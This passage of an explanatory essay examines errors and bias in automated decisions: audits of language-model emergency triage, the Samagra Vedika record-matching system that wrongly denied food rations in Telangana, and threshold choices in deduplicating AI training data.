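This design doesn't depend on a nurse's opinion of who was more urgent. However, the researchers added each detail to a patient known to have deteriorated, so every switch counts as an error. If frequent visitors are less likely to deteriorate, a model could follow an accurate pattern and still fail. A hospital might reject the pattern anyway, since using it would make some very sick people wait because of their past visits.

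The researchers also compared neutral with stigmatising wording. Alexander reports that the stigmatising phrases always caused more harmful switches than the neutral ones, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. One pair was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These phrases state different facts, and somebody who injected heroin today faces different immediate risks from somebody on stable treatment. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the information rather than the stigma. An auditor who treats the two phrases as equivalent has to decide that this difference doesn't matter.

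### Emergencies and a consumer chatbot

People also use chatbots to decide whether to go to hospital. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and reported within weeks that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases in January 2026, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Three physicians had assigned each case to one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, barriers such as a lack of insurance, and whether the patient mentioned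 someone else's opinion, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious.

The chatbot under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (52%), advising patients to see a doctor in a day or two. These answers concerned only two situations, each written with and without test results. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 answers. The study therefore found a serious weakness in how the chatbot handles emergencies that develop gradually, but 52% is not a reliable estimate of its error rate for emergencies in general.

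Other people's opinions had a strong effect in the borderline cases. The recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers when the patient reported such an opinion and in 3.3% when the patient did not. The odds ratio was 11.7 after adjusting for differences between cases. Just over half of all shifts were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the shifts that followed a reported opinion stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

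Race and sex had no significant effect. The chatbot under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but the results are compatible with a true rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients. Adding normal blood test results, a detail that fairness audits rarely vary, had a much clearer effect in the case of a patient who had suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. The chatbot showed a crisis helpline in all 16 versions of the case without test results and in none of the 16 with them, although the tests have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

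Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic version of each of the same 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the original instructions, the models had to answer with one of four letters and could not ask questions, and they under-triaged the four emergency cases in 17% of their answers. ChatGPT Health had got one of those four basic versions wrong. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When they required a letter in reply to the same rewritten messages, it was 21%.

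Every free answer counted as under-triage had advised same-day care. The scale has no such level, so the scorers put this advice in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many of the free answers also told the patient what else to check for, and to seek more urgent care if they found it. Same-day care may still be too slow for a worsening asthma attack, but it is much safer than waiting two days, and the four-level scale puts both in the same category.

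### Why the results differ

The table shows how little the studies have in common.

| Study | Models | Cases | Effect of race or sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health (GPT-5-mini) | 60 written cases, 16 versions each | None significant, but wide margins of error |
| Young and Matthews | Five, including Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 9,346 pairs based on hospital records | Women less urgent in two models |
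| Wong | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini | One set of symptoms, 630 runs | Young women much less urgent |
| Wang and colleagues | Teams of Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 or Llama | 120 cases based on hospital records | Black patients slightly more urgent |
| UT Southwestern | Three open-source models | Pairs of real patients | No consistent harm from race |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Ramaswamy and colleagues could not have detected a racial gap as small as the one Wang and colleagues found. Results also depend on the illness. In Young and Matthews' audit, Gemini-3-Flash showed no bias against women below the age of 45, but the bias reached about two to one from 65. The gap Wong found affected young women and disappeared at 65. These findings are compatible because Wong tested a complaint for which the models suspected a disease of younger women.

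An auditor who changes one fact about a patient must still decide what else should change with it. Young and Matthews changed the patient's first name along with the gender, since a man called Keisha would be unusual. When they changed the gender but kept the name, DeepSeek still put women at a disadvantage, with a ratio of 1.57, but Gemini's ratio was exactly 1, or no difference. Whether Gemini counts as biased against women therefore depends on whether the auditor thinks changing a patient's gender includes changing the name.

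OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models than the ones in these studies, so the exact figures are out of date. Open models may stay in use longer, because a hospital can run them on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere. Newer or larger models are not necessarily fairer. Wong's models were newer than most of those in Young and Matthews' audit, and Aljohani and colleagues found that several large or medical models changed their urgency levels more often than small general ones.

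### Facts that matter only sometimes

A triage system should not ignore age, because a fever that is harmless in a ten-year-old can be an emergency in a newborn. In their blind test, Young and Matthews removed age along with name and gender, and all five models then agreed less with the nurses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Gemini's score fell only from 0.60 to 0.58, but DeepSeek's fell from 0.54 to 0.45 and Nemotron's from 0.44 to 0.21.

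When Young and Matthews removed the name and gender but kept age, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25, compared with 1.00 in the full blind test. They conclude that age carries part of the bias against women. The difference between these ratios doesn't support that conclusion. The first test compared the cases that kept age with the original cases, but the full blind test compared the blinded cases with each other. Those texts were identical, so their ratio should be about 1 whether or not age matters.

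Young and Matthews left 22 cases out of the pairs because they involved pregnancy or organs that only one sex has, but sex can be relevant in other cases too. Sudden lower abdominal pain in a woman of 30 may be an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal, so a nurse has a reason to see her before a man with the same pain. An audit that counted every difference between the sexes as bias would penalise a model for good care. DeepSeek erred in the other direction. It rated the woman with abdominal pain as less urgent more than twice as often as it did the man.

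Removing sex from the record would prevent the mistake but also the good care. It might not remove the bias either, since *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports that indirect clues can still carry bias after the explicit identifiers are gone. Wong proposes that software should judge urgency separately from the most likely diagnosis. A designer could go further and let the software use sex to add a dangerous condition to the possibilities, such as an ectopic pregnancy, but never to rule one out, such as a brain tumour. That rule would cause more false alarms, and it makes sense only if missing an emergency is worse than a false alarm.

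A different problem is that a model may respond to crowding in the department, which affects how long a child will wait but does not make the child less ill. When Aljohani and colleagues added that a child had arrived during a busy night or weekend, their retrained model chose a less urgent level in 10.5% of cases, compared with 6.5% for an ordinary weekday.

### No agreed correct level

Researchers can check a model for consistency without knowing the right answer, but they need a reference judgement to say that it under-triages patients. In hospital data, the usual reference is the urgency level a nurse assigned, which is often wrong. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* cites evidence from about five million visits that staff misjudged roughly a third of the most serious cases, with error rates that differed by race and sex.

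Gemini, the most accurate model in Young and Matthews' audit, matched the nurse's level in only 44% of cases. Some of the mismatches are clearly serious, since Gemini put 78% of the nurses' level 1 patients at level 2. For others, nobody knows whether the nurse or the model was right. A model that agreed perfectly with nurses would also reproduce their biases. Aljohani and colleagues trained their best model on more than 117,000 cases with levels assigned by nurses, so the fact that its answers stayed stable when they added a line about race does not show that it learned the right levels.

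A panel of doctors is an alternative. The three physicians in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study agreed closely, but they had worked from the same guidelines. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked another physician to review 15 answers that had already caused disagreement. The level this physician thought appropriate fell within the panel's accepted range for only 6 of them. These cases were unusually hard, but those are the ones for which a reference is most needed.

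Judging urgency by later outcomes avoids relying on anyone's first impression, but treatment affects those outcomes. If staff see a patient quickly and the patient recovers, the case may look in the record as if it was never urgent. Hospital admission is also partly a decision by doctors, much as removal from home is a decision by a court. And as with the cost-based risk score, a patient who is likely to get worse is not always the one early treatment would help most.

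Even with a reference, researchers have to decide which errors count. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%. The lowest rate came from a study that counted only errors that could cause harm. A buyer who compared the two figures directly might choose a product because its study counted fewer kinds of error.

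### Evidence that AI support helps

In 2024 Healthcare Dive reported a study in which a language model read pairs of patient histories and picked the more urgent patient 89% of the time. On a subset of the pairs, it did about as well as a physician. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models handled missing data and unfamiliar patients better than older machine learning methods, but also favoured certain combinations of sex and race.

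Ashour and El-Banna (2026) provide the broadest summary in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a review of 27 studies of AI and remote triage. Four of the studies tested how well AI could identify adult emergency patients who would deteriorate or need critical care. In their combined results, AI gave a patient who later deteriorated or needed critical care a higher risk than one who did not about 87% of the time. AI did better in the four studies that directly compared it with another method.

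A hospital still has to choose a threshold for action, so ranking patients well is not enough to save lives. Ashour and El-Banna estimate that AI support could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, along with 45 to 120 more false alarms. These estimates come from a model with assumed thresholds, not from observed patients. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much each false alarm harms the people who wait longer because of it. The review concludes that the evidence does not yet establish better outcomes for patients, and that few of the tools have been adequately tested outside the hospitals that developed them.

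Evidence from actual use is rarer. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues of a tool that advised triage nurses. Nurses using the tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. Both are worthwhile improvements, although neither is a direct measure of patients' health. Because nurses worked with the tool, the study is weaker evidence about a language model that assigns urgency levels by itself.

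## Matching welfare records in Telangana

A government that combines databases often has to work out whether two records with similar names belong to the same person. In the Indian state of Telangana, officials refused subsidised food to a woman named Bismillah Bee after software confused her husband with a man who owned a car.

Bee's story comes from the Pulitzer Center investigation *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), also published by Al Jazeera. At 67, she was peeling garlic for a living and sharing three rooms in a Hyderabad slum with 12 relatives. She and her husband had been entitled to buy up to 12 kg of rice at 1 rupee per kilogram, when the market price was about 40. Officials cancelled her food security card in 2016, took four years to deal with her renewal application, and rejected the application in 2021 because the family supposedly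 had a car. The car belonged to another man, Syed Hyder Ali, whose name was similar to that of her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller.

ASEEM, a local charity, helped Bee find the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials then admitted the mistake but still refused her, saying the family's income was too high. The investigation found that it was not. By January 2024 she had gone more than seven years without the ration.

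### How the system decides who is eligible

The software that linked Syed Ali to the car is part of a system called Samagra Vedika. Posidex Technologies, a private company, built it in 2016 for the Hyderabad police, who wanted profiles of people of interest. The state tried it on food security cards the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. It searches up to 30 government databases and combines the results into one profile per person. The databases include records of vehicles, houses, land, pensions, and electricity and water connections.

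Food security cards are for families with a yearly income below 150,000 rupees in rural areas or 200,000 in urban ones. A family does not qualify if it has a four-wheeled vehicle, or if any member has a regular job or owns a business such as a shop. If Samagra Vedika finds a close enough match between a claimant and a record that would disqualify the family, it labels the claimant ineligible.

One false match can therefore disqualify a whole family, so larger families run a greater risk. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance of a false match in each of five databases of cars, jobs, property and so on. If the errors are independent, someone who lives alone has a 2.5% chance of at least one false match, while a family of ten has a 22% chance. The child welfare tool in Allegheny County had a similar effect, because it labelled each household by its highest-scoring child.

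Officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but they seem to have done little checking. Tapasya (2024), in *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part II)*, reports that officials interviewed for the reporting, which covered three states, followed the decision on their screens and looked into a case only after somebody complained.

### How entity resolution links records

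The human rights organisation Amnesty International explained the underlying technique in a 2024 study of Samagra Vedika. The state's databases all contain names, addresses and dates of birth, but clerks record them in different ways. One database might have "N Radha Murali Krishna" and another "N Radha Muralee Krishna". A program that required identical spelling would miss many true matches.

The state had more than 380 million records. Informatics, an Indian government magazine, reports that the state's household survey covered 38.6 million people, which suggests about ten records per person. Comparing every record with every other would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons. Entity resolution software therefore begins with "blocking", which discards hopeless pairs and groups records that are likely to be similar. For example, a program might compare only records from the same district,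 but it would then never link a man to a car he had registered in another district.

The program next compares the fields of each remaining pair and scores how likely the two records are to describe the same person. Finally, a clustering step groups the matched records, with each group representing one person. If "Syed Ali" and "Syed H. Ali" each match "S. Ali" but not each other, a program that follows every link will still treat all three records as belonging to one man.

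Samagra Vedika appears to compare names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names, judging by a presentation the state gave to the World Bank. Amnesty could not establish how much weight each field carries or what score counts as a match, because Posidex's method is not public.

### What a shared surname is worth

The standard way to score a pair is the Fellegi-Sunter method, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. Samagra Vedika may work differently, and the numbers here are invented.

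For each field, the method compares how often a result, such as a match, occurs in true pairs (two records of one person) and in false pairs (records of two different people). Suppose surnames match in 90% of true pairs and 1% of false pairs. A match is then 90 times as common in true pairs as in false ones, so it adds log2(90), or about 6.5, to the score. Using logarithms means the program can add up the evidence from different fields, and each extra point doubles the odds that the pair is true.

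Addresses differ in 40% of true pairs, since people move house, and in 95% of false pairs. A different address therefore adds log2(0.40/0.95), or about −1.2, to the score. Two records with the same surname and different addresses score about 5.2. The program merges them if the threshold is 5 but not if it is 6.

A pair that scores 5.2 can still be more likely to be false than true. The score makes the odds of a true pair about 38 times higher, but if only 1 in 100 of the pairs compared is true, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 38:99. Fellegi and Sunter's original method had two thresholds, and people checked the pairs that scored between them.

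Suppose that in one community, 10% of false pairs share a surname. A shared surname there should add only log2(9), or about 3.2, which lowers the total to about 1.9. A program that uses the 1% figure for everyone will still score the pair at 5.2 and merge it at a threshold of 5. The table shows the errors such a program makes if the two fields are independent.

| Threshold | True pairs missed | False pairs merged, most people | False pairs merged, this community |
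|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 6 | 46% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

At a threshold of 5, a shared surname is enough to merge two records, while at 6 the address must match as well. The stricter threshold greatly reduces false merges for everyone, but they remain ten times as common in this community.

If a designer gave the program the correct surname figure for the community and left the threshold at 5, the program would merge the community's records only when the address also matched. False merges in the community would fall from 10% to 0.5%, but missed matches would rise from 10% to 46%, so its car owners would escape detection more often than car owners elsewhere. Adding a field that distinguishes people with the same surname, such as the father's name, could reduce both errors. Syed and Ali are both common names among Indian Muslims, so without such a field, a match on them should be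 treated as weak evidence that two records belong to the same person.

### Which error costs more

Telangana's government has said that the software "never misses the right match" and produces the "least number of false positives". No threshold can achieve both when the scores of true and false pairs overlap, as they do in the table.

David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty, told the Pulitzer Center investigation that governments have an incentive to tolerate false merges, because they must find enough fraud to justify the system's cost. This is plausible, since Posidex advertises savings of "a few hundred crores" a year, or several billion rupees, and the state's presentation to the World Bank began with savings and mentioned false accusations of fraud much later. However, outsiders cannot tell how Telangana balanced the two errors without knowing the threshold.

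Engineers often choose a threshold by giving each kind of error a cost in money and minimising the total. Bee's 12 kg of rice was worth about 468 rupees more than she paid for it. If the program misses a car owner, the state loses that amount, and if it wrongly links a poor family to a car, the family loses it. This method treats the two errors as equally bad, although only the second may leave somebody hungry. If the calculation includes only public spending, wrongly linking a family to a car counts as a saving.

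When people need a match to be paid, missed matches harm them instead. India's rural employment scheme pays workers through Aadhaar, the national identity number, and the details on their job card, identity record and bank account must match. Rebelo (2025), in *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*, reports that many Adivasis (indigenous people) have several names with alternate spellings, and that a one-letter difference can exclude them. A looser threshold would help these workers, but in the food scheme it would disqualify more people like Bee. A government that reuses the same matches for both purposes will therefore harm somebody whichever threshold it picks.

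### Wrong matches, wrong records and the rule itself

The link between Syed Ali and the car was a matching error, and the vehicle record itself may have been accurate. The later claim about Bee's income was a different problem, since a family can lose its card over a false figure even when the software has identified the right person. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) attributes some exclusions to inaccurate predictions of income. In the state of Haryana, a family database listed living people as dead, and they lost their pensions. Raising the matching threshold does not correct a false income or a false death record.

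The eligibility rule can also exclude people in need even when every match and record is correct. The urban income limit is 200,000 rupees per family, whatever the family's size. At that limit, a family of two has 100,000 rupees per person and a family of 13 has about 15,400, but the rule treats them alike. The ban on four-wheelers treats an old van needed for work like a wealthy family's second car. Bee also qualified under other criteria, as a widow and as a person over 60, so somebody had to decide whether those facts outweighed a car or a high income. A home visit can reveal a wrong match and may reveal a wrong record, but an official who finds a poor family with an old van still has to apply the rule.

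### The courts and the recheck

From 2014 to 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food security cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all of these decisions, because the state only introduced it in 2016. Many of the families may also have been ineligible. In 2026 the Deccan Chronicle, citing official records, reported only 411,306 cancellations since the state was formed in 2014. ASEEM activist S. Q. Masood says the state's chief secretary gave the Supreme Court a total of about two million, which is closer to the higher figure.

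Masood had challenged the cancellations in the Telangana High Court, which dismissed the case in March 2021 on the ground that the pandemic lockdown was over. The Supreme Court of India disagreed in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022) and ordered the state to check all the cancelled cards in the field, consider complaints without undue delay, and explain what checks it had made before cancelling the cards. The News Minute reported that the state had used 17 parameters, and that the judges thought it should have been more cautious. *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'* (Chowdhury, 2022) records that they also reminded the state that the case was "not a luxury litigation". The order dealt with procedure and did not require the state to disclose the software or its threshold.

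The state received 491,899 applications for a recheck. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. If it approved the rest at the same rate, about 37,000 applicants in total would get their cards back.

The investigation treats 7.5% as the minimum share of wrongful rejections. The figure is good evidence that many eligible families lost their cards, but it is imprecise because some families' circumstances may have changed since the cancellation, and about three quarters of the cancelled cards never led to an application. It also combines false matches with every other reason for a wrongful cancellation, so it isn't directly comparable with the government's claim that the software assigns a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases.

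Maher Bee, whose husband is paralysed in one leg and unable to drive, had also lost her claim because of a car the family did not own. The High Court declared her eligible in November 2023, but she would not get food until the state issued new cards. The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists, says a second petitioner received a similar ruling and also had to wait.

### The state's defence

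Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's information technology department, defended the system by comparing it with the earlier in-person checks, which he said depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. He also said that several departments had tested the software on samples and found "very high levels of accuracy". The comparison is reasonable, since human inspectors take bribes and also make mistakes, but the state did not publish the tests, so outsiders cannot tell which method wrongly refused more families. Posidex declined to be interviewed and did not respond to Amnesty.

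Ranjan also told South First that the software's efficiency in filtering spurious applications had risen from 84% to 95%. He said Al Jazeera had found only one genuine applicant who was excluded. But Al Jazeera's reporters had confirmed three wrongful exclusions, and the state's own recheck had approved thousands of cards.

If the 95% means that the software catches 95% of spurious applications, it doesn't measure how many genuine ones the software rejects. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 applications are spurious. The software catches 9,500 of them, but if it also rejects 5% of the genuine applications, it turns away 4,500 eligible families, and nearly a third of all rejections are wrong.

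### Amnesty's unfinished audit

The journalists asked for the source code under India's Right to Information Act, but the state refused because Posidex had "rights over" it. The law allows officials to withhold trade secrets unless a larger public interest justifies disclosure, and Amnesty notes that the department did not consider whether there was one. The journalists also struggled to find out how many errors there had been. Shrivastava (2024), in *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part I)*, recalls that the team filed more than 50 information requests and eventually worked out the totals from papers presented to the courts and the state assembly.

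In 2023 Amnesty tried to avoid the problem by testing EntityMatch, the general product on which Samagra Vedika is based. Researchers planned to submit invented records and see which ones the software linked. Because they would write the records themselves, they would know which pairs were true matches. They had learned how the state's data were organised from replies to the journalists' information requests, so they could make the records realistic.

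The researchers hoped that varying the records, including the number of true pairs, would show whether the software excluded eligible families, how well it found real duplicates, and whether it made more mistakes about some groups than others. After a year they had to give up, mainly because access to EntityMatch was too expensive. Buyers of such software may also have to sign a confidentiality agreement, which could prevent researchers from publishing what they find.

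A completed test would have had limits too. Telangana's version may use different fields and a different threshold from the general product, and testers cannot use invented records to measure how many mistakes the real databases contain. Amnesty says that auditors would ideally have the data, the documentation and the code. To count false merges, they would need to take a random sample of the pairs the software had linked and visit the families to check whether both records belonged to the same person. To count missed matches, they would also need a sample of the pairs it had not linked.

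### Whether some groups suffer more errors

Auditors could use samples like these to compare error rates by religion, caste and language. They need this breakdown because the overall rate can be low even when one group's rate is high. If the community with common surnames in the earlier example makes up 5% of the population, the average rate of false merges at a threshold of 5 is 1.45%, although the community's own rate is 10%.

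The evidence from India so far consists of individual cases, not error rates. Rebelo's account of Adivasi workers gives good reason to expect more missed matches among people whose names have several spellings, but no estimate of how many more. Many of the families in the Telangana court cases came to the journalists through ASEEM, which works with marginalised communities in Hyderabad, so they are not a representative sample. Neither the state nor Posidex had released verifiable accuracy data when the investigation appeared, so outsiders could not calculate error rates for each group.

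### The system since 2024

Telangana kept using Samagra Vedika after the investigation. In January 2024, South First reported that the state had already received two million applications for new ration cards and was using the same technology to assess them. Masood urged the state to check applications by hand and to tell applicants when it rejected them, because some families did not find out for months. That year, Amnesty described the system as a regular part of welfare administration and listed similar projects in Haryana, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, and Jammu and Kashmir.

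In mid-2026, social media messages warned cardholders that they could lose their rations if they did not complete an electronic identity check. Officials said they had no plans to cancel cards at that stage, according to the Deccan Chronicle. Reddy (2026) reported in *Telangana Govt To Distribute 1.05cr Smart Ration Cards to Beneficiaries in Aug* that the state was also preparing to distribute 10.5 million "smart" ration cards in August, meant to make food recipients' data easier to manage. The new cards can make it simpler to collect rice, but they do not prevent false matches in the underlying records.

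In November 2026 the state's rural development minister, Seethakka, said that 463,000 people were receiving pensions and that the selection was transparent, according to the Telugu-language newspaper Andhra Jyothy (2026). Outsiders could test such a claim if the state published the fields it compares, the threshold it uses and the results of its accuracy checks.

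## Removing copies from training data and social media

Telangana's software treated two men as one because their names were similar. Exact copies of a picture or text are easier to identify, because the files match byte for byte, but most of the copies people want to remove are not exact. Websites crop and resize the same photo, and shops reuse a product description with a few words changed. A program therefore needs a rule for how far two files may differ and still count as copies. Even an exact match may not be enough reason to treat two posts as alike, since two people can post the same picture for opposite reasons.

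AI developers use software to remove copies from the text and images they train models on. Social media companies use similar software to find new posts of pictures they have already banned.

### Hashes and angles

The strictest method uses an exact hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same code, but changing one pixel or comma produces a completely different one. This method almost never matches two different items, but it misses nearly every altered copy.

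For text, *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025) contrasts exact hashes with MinHash, which finds near-copies by comparing samples of each document. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) used MinHash in *FineWeb2* to prepare web text in more than 1,000 languages. Their program splits each document into overlapping runs of five words and takes 14 sets of eight samples from them. Two documents match if all eight samples agree in at least one set. If s is the share of all their runs that appear in both documents, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5% when s is 0.5 and 92% when s is 0.8. The choice of 14 and 8 therefore sets an approximate threshold for how much two documents must overlap to count as near-copies.

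A perceptual hash is a code that changes only a little when a picture changes a little. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid and records 1 for each cell brighter than average and 0 for each darker one. A program then counts how many bits differ between two pictures' codes. In an invented example with 16 cells, somebody posts a photo of a protester holding a placard, and the program compares three other pictures with it.

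| Picture | Code | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Original photo | 0110 1001 1001 0110 | 0 |
| The same photo, saved at lower quality | 0110 1001 1001 0111 | 1 |
| The same protester with a different slogan | 0110 1011 1101 0100 | 3 |
| The original with white rounded corners | 1111 1001 1001 1111 | 4 |

If the program allows two bits to differ, only the low-quality version counts as a copy. If it allows three, the photo with the other slogan also counts, even if the slogans express opposite demands. The program still misses the version with rounded corners, and any limit high enough to include it would also include the photo with the other slogan. Real systems use longer codes, often 64 or 256 bits, which capture more detail but still need a limit.

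Embeddings let a program match items that look different but have similar content. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A threshold of 0.97 allows an angle of up to about 14 degrees.

### SemDeDup step by step

In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to remove "semantic duplicates", items with largely the same content that exact hashing doesn't match. They tested it mainly on LAION-440M, a collection of 440 million captioned pictures from the web.

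First, a model called CLIP turns each picture into an embedding. The k-means method then divides the embeddings into 50,000 clusters. Within each cluster, the program compares every picture with every other and counts two as duplicates if their cosine similarity reaches the threshold. Finally, it keeps the picture in each group of duplicates that is least similar to the cluster's centre and deletes the rest. It does not use the captions.

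Clustering reduces the number of comparisons about 40,000-fold. As with blocking in entity resolution, the program never compares two copies that end up in different clusters.

The threshold has a large effect on how much data remains.

| Similarity needed to count as duplicates | Largest angle allowed | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.5° | 80% |
| 0.97 | 14° | 72% |
| 0.93 | 22° | 63% |
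| 0.876 | 29° | 50% |
| 0.74 | 42° | 20% |

At the strictest setting, the program matches only pictures that look identical to a person. Slightly looser settings also match crops and colour changes of the same picture. Still looser settings match pictures of different things, such as two golden retrievers in two parks. Abbas and colleagues call such pairs redundant rather than duplicate, but a loose threshold removes them too.

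The researchers chose the threshold by hand, trying values on a tenth of the clusters until the remaining data was the size they wanted. Whether two photos counted as the same therefore depended on how much data they wanted to keep. This is reasonable if the aim is to save computing time, but the result is not an estimate of how many pictures on the web are copies.

A model trained on half the pictures took half as long to train and was less than half a percentage point worse on a standard test of image recognition. Deduplication took about 1% of the computing time needed to train on the full data. A model trained on 63% of the pictures had higher average accuracy over 24 tests than one trained on all of them, though its results on individual tests ranged from 6 points worse, for aerial photos, to 15 points better, for handwritten digits.

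Removing copies also reduces a privacy risk, because models are more likely to memorise repeated text, which may contain personal details. *SEDD* (2025), which presents faster deduplication software, adds that near-copies shared by the training and test data inflate a model's scores. Developers use the method widely enough that NVIDIA includes its steps in a data preparation tool. According to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), the same approach removed about 30% of the training videos for a set of video models, keeping the copy with the highest resolution.

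### Which copy to keep

Semantic deduplication may group similar photos of different people as "duplicates", so it can matter which one a program keeps, unlike with identical copies. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this affects how well models work for different groups.

They trained three versions of CLIP on LAION-400M, a related collection with 375 million pictures still available. One model learned from all the pictures, one from the half that SemDeDup kept, and one from a half chosen with a new rule. The rule starts with a list of 110 descriptions that combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. Within each cluster, the program tracks which description the pictures chosen so far match least well. From the next group of duplicates, it keeps the picture that best fits that description.

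The program does this separately for each cluster. Otherwise, it might make up for having too few women among the doctors by keeping more women among the nurses.

The researchers then asked each model to sort photos of people into 52 categories, mostly occupations. For each category, they compared how often the model correctly recognised members from each of two groups. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

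| Gap | All pictures | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine, average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Masculine and feminine, largest | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Lighter and darker skin, largest | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and older, average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

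SemDeDup widened the gender gaps and had mixed effects on the other gaps. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on every comparison except the one between middle-aged and younger people. In a separate test of image searches, FairDeDup's results were less skewed than SemDeDup's for gender and race. For age, they were less skewed on one measure and more skewed on two others.

To see what the two rules removed, Slyman and colleagues applied them to a smaller set of photos with labels for gender, skin tone and age. People whom the annotators did not see as masculine made up 32.92% of the full set, 31.91% after SemDeDup and 32.29% after FairDeDup. In a set of 1,000 photos, their number would fall from 329 to 319 with SemDeDup and to 323 with FairDeDup. The difference between the two rules was consistent over ten repetitions, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it is small.

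These figures do not support the claim that deduplication erases women from training data. They also cannot explain the wider gender gaps in the trained models, because the labelled photos were not the training data. The researchers trained only one model on each data set, so some differences between the models may come from chance variation in training.

The better argument for changing the rule is that it barely reduces accuracy. On six common tests, the FairDeDup model scored at most 0.8 percentage points below the one trained on all the data. Abbas and colleagues had already found that keeping a random picture from each set of similar pictures worked about as well as their rule. Developers can therefore choose the rule on other grounds. But somebody still has to write the list of groups, and the program relies on CLIP's associations between words and people's appearance, which may be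 biased.

### What else disappears

Newer research suggests that false matches may be the larger problem. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a collection of web pages for training language models, used GPT-4o to check whether pairs of pages with similar embeddings were really duplicates. Even at similarities of 0.99 or more, 37.5% of the pairs were not duplicates, and between 0.90 and 0.92, 85% were not. The error rates differed between embedding models, so a threshold that works with one may not work with another.

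CuraWeb's developers responded by requiring more evidence. After a first strict check, a page gets points for each similar page, from 2 for a similarity just above 0.90 to 8 for one of at least 0.99. The program deletes the page at 10 points, so one close match is not enough. This lowered the error rate in the top band to 28%, which is still high.

Some pages were removed because they shared a template. *CuraWeb* treats tax calculators for different places as equivalent in meaning if they differ only in the rates. The fiftieth calculator adds almost nothing for a model learning how English sentences work, but the rate is the only part of the page that matters to someone who asks the model about the tax in one state.

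Semantic deduplication reduced the share of science and technology documents in CuraWeb from 25.1% to 19.5%. The total document counts before and after imply that it removed about 37% of science and technology documents and 13% of all others. Many of the removed technical pages may have been calculators and other repetitive pages. But the developers had designed the points system partly to protect technical material, and they later restored its share by sampling valuable documents more often.

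Translations are a harder case. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that what counts as a duplicate depends on the model. The researchers took 1,000 English texts with Chinese, French and German translations and measured how training on each version would change a model. In weak models, the changes from a text and its translation were no more alike than those from unrelated texts. In more capable models, they were much more alike, so a translation acts more like a second copy.

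Kazdan and colleagues estimated the harm from repetition by training small models on exact repeats, so their evidence about translations is indirect. A developer who removed translations as copies would have to keep one language and delete the other, but a German reader would be unlikely to call the English version the same document. Penedo and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for copies separately within each language.

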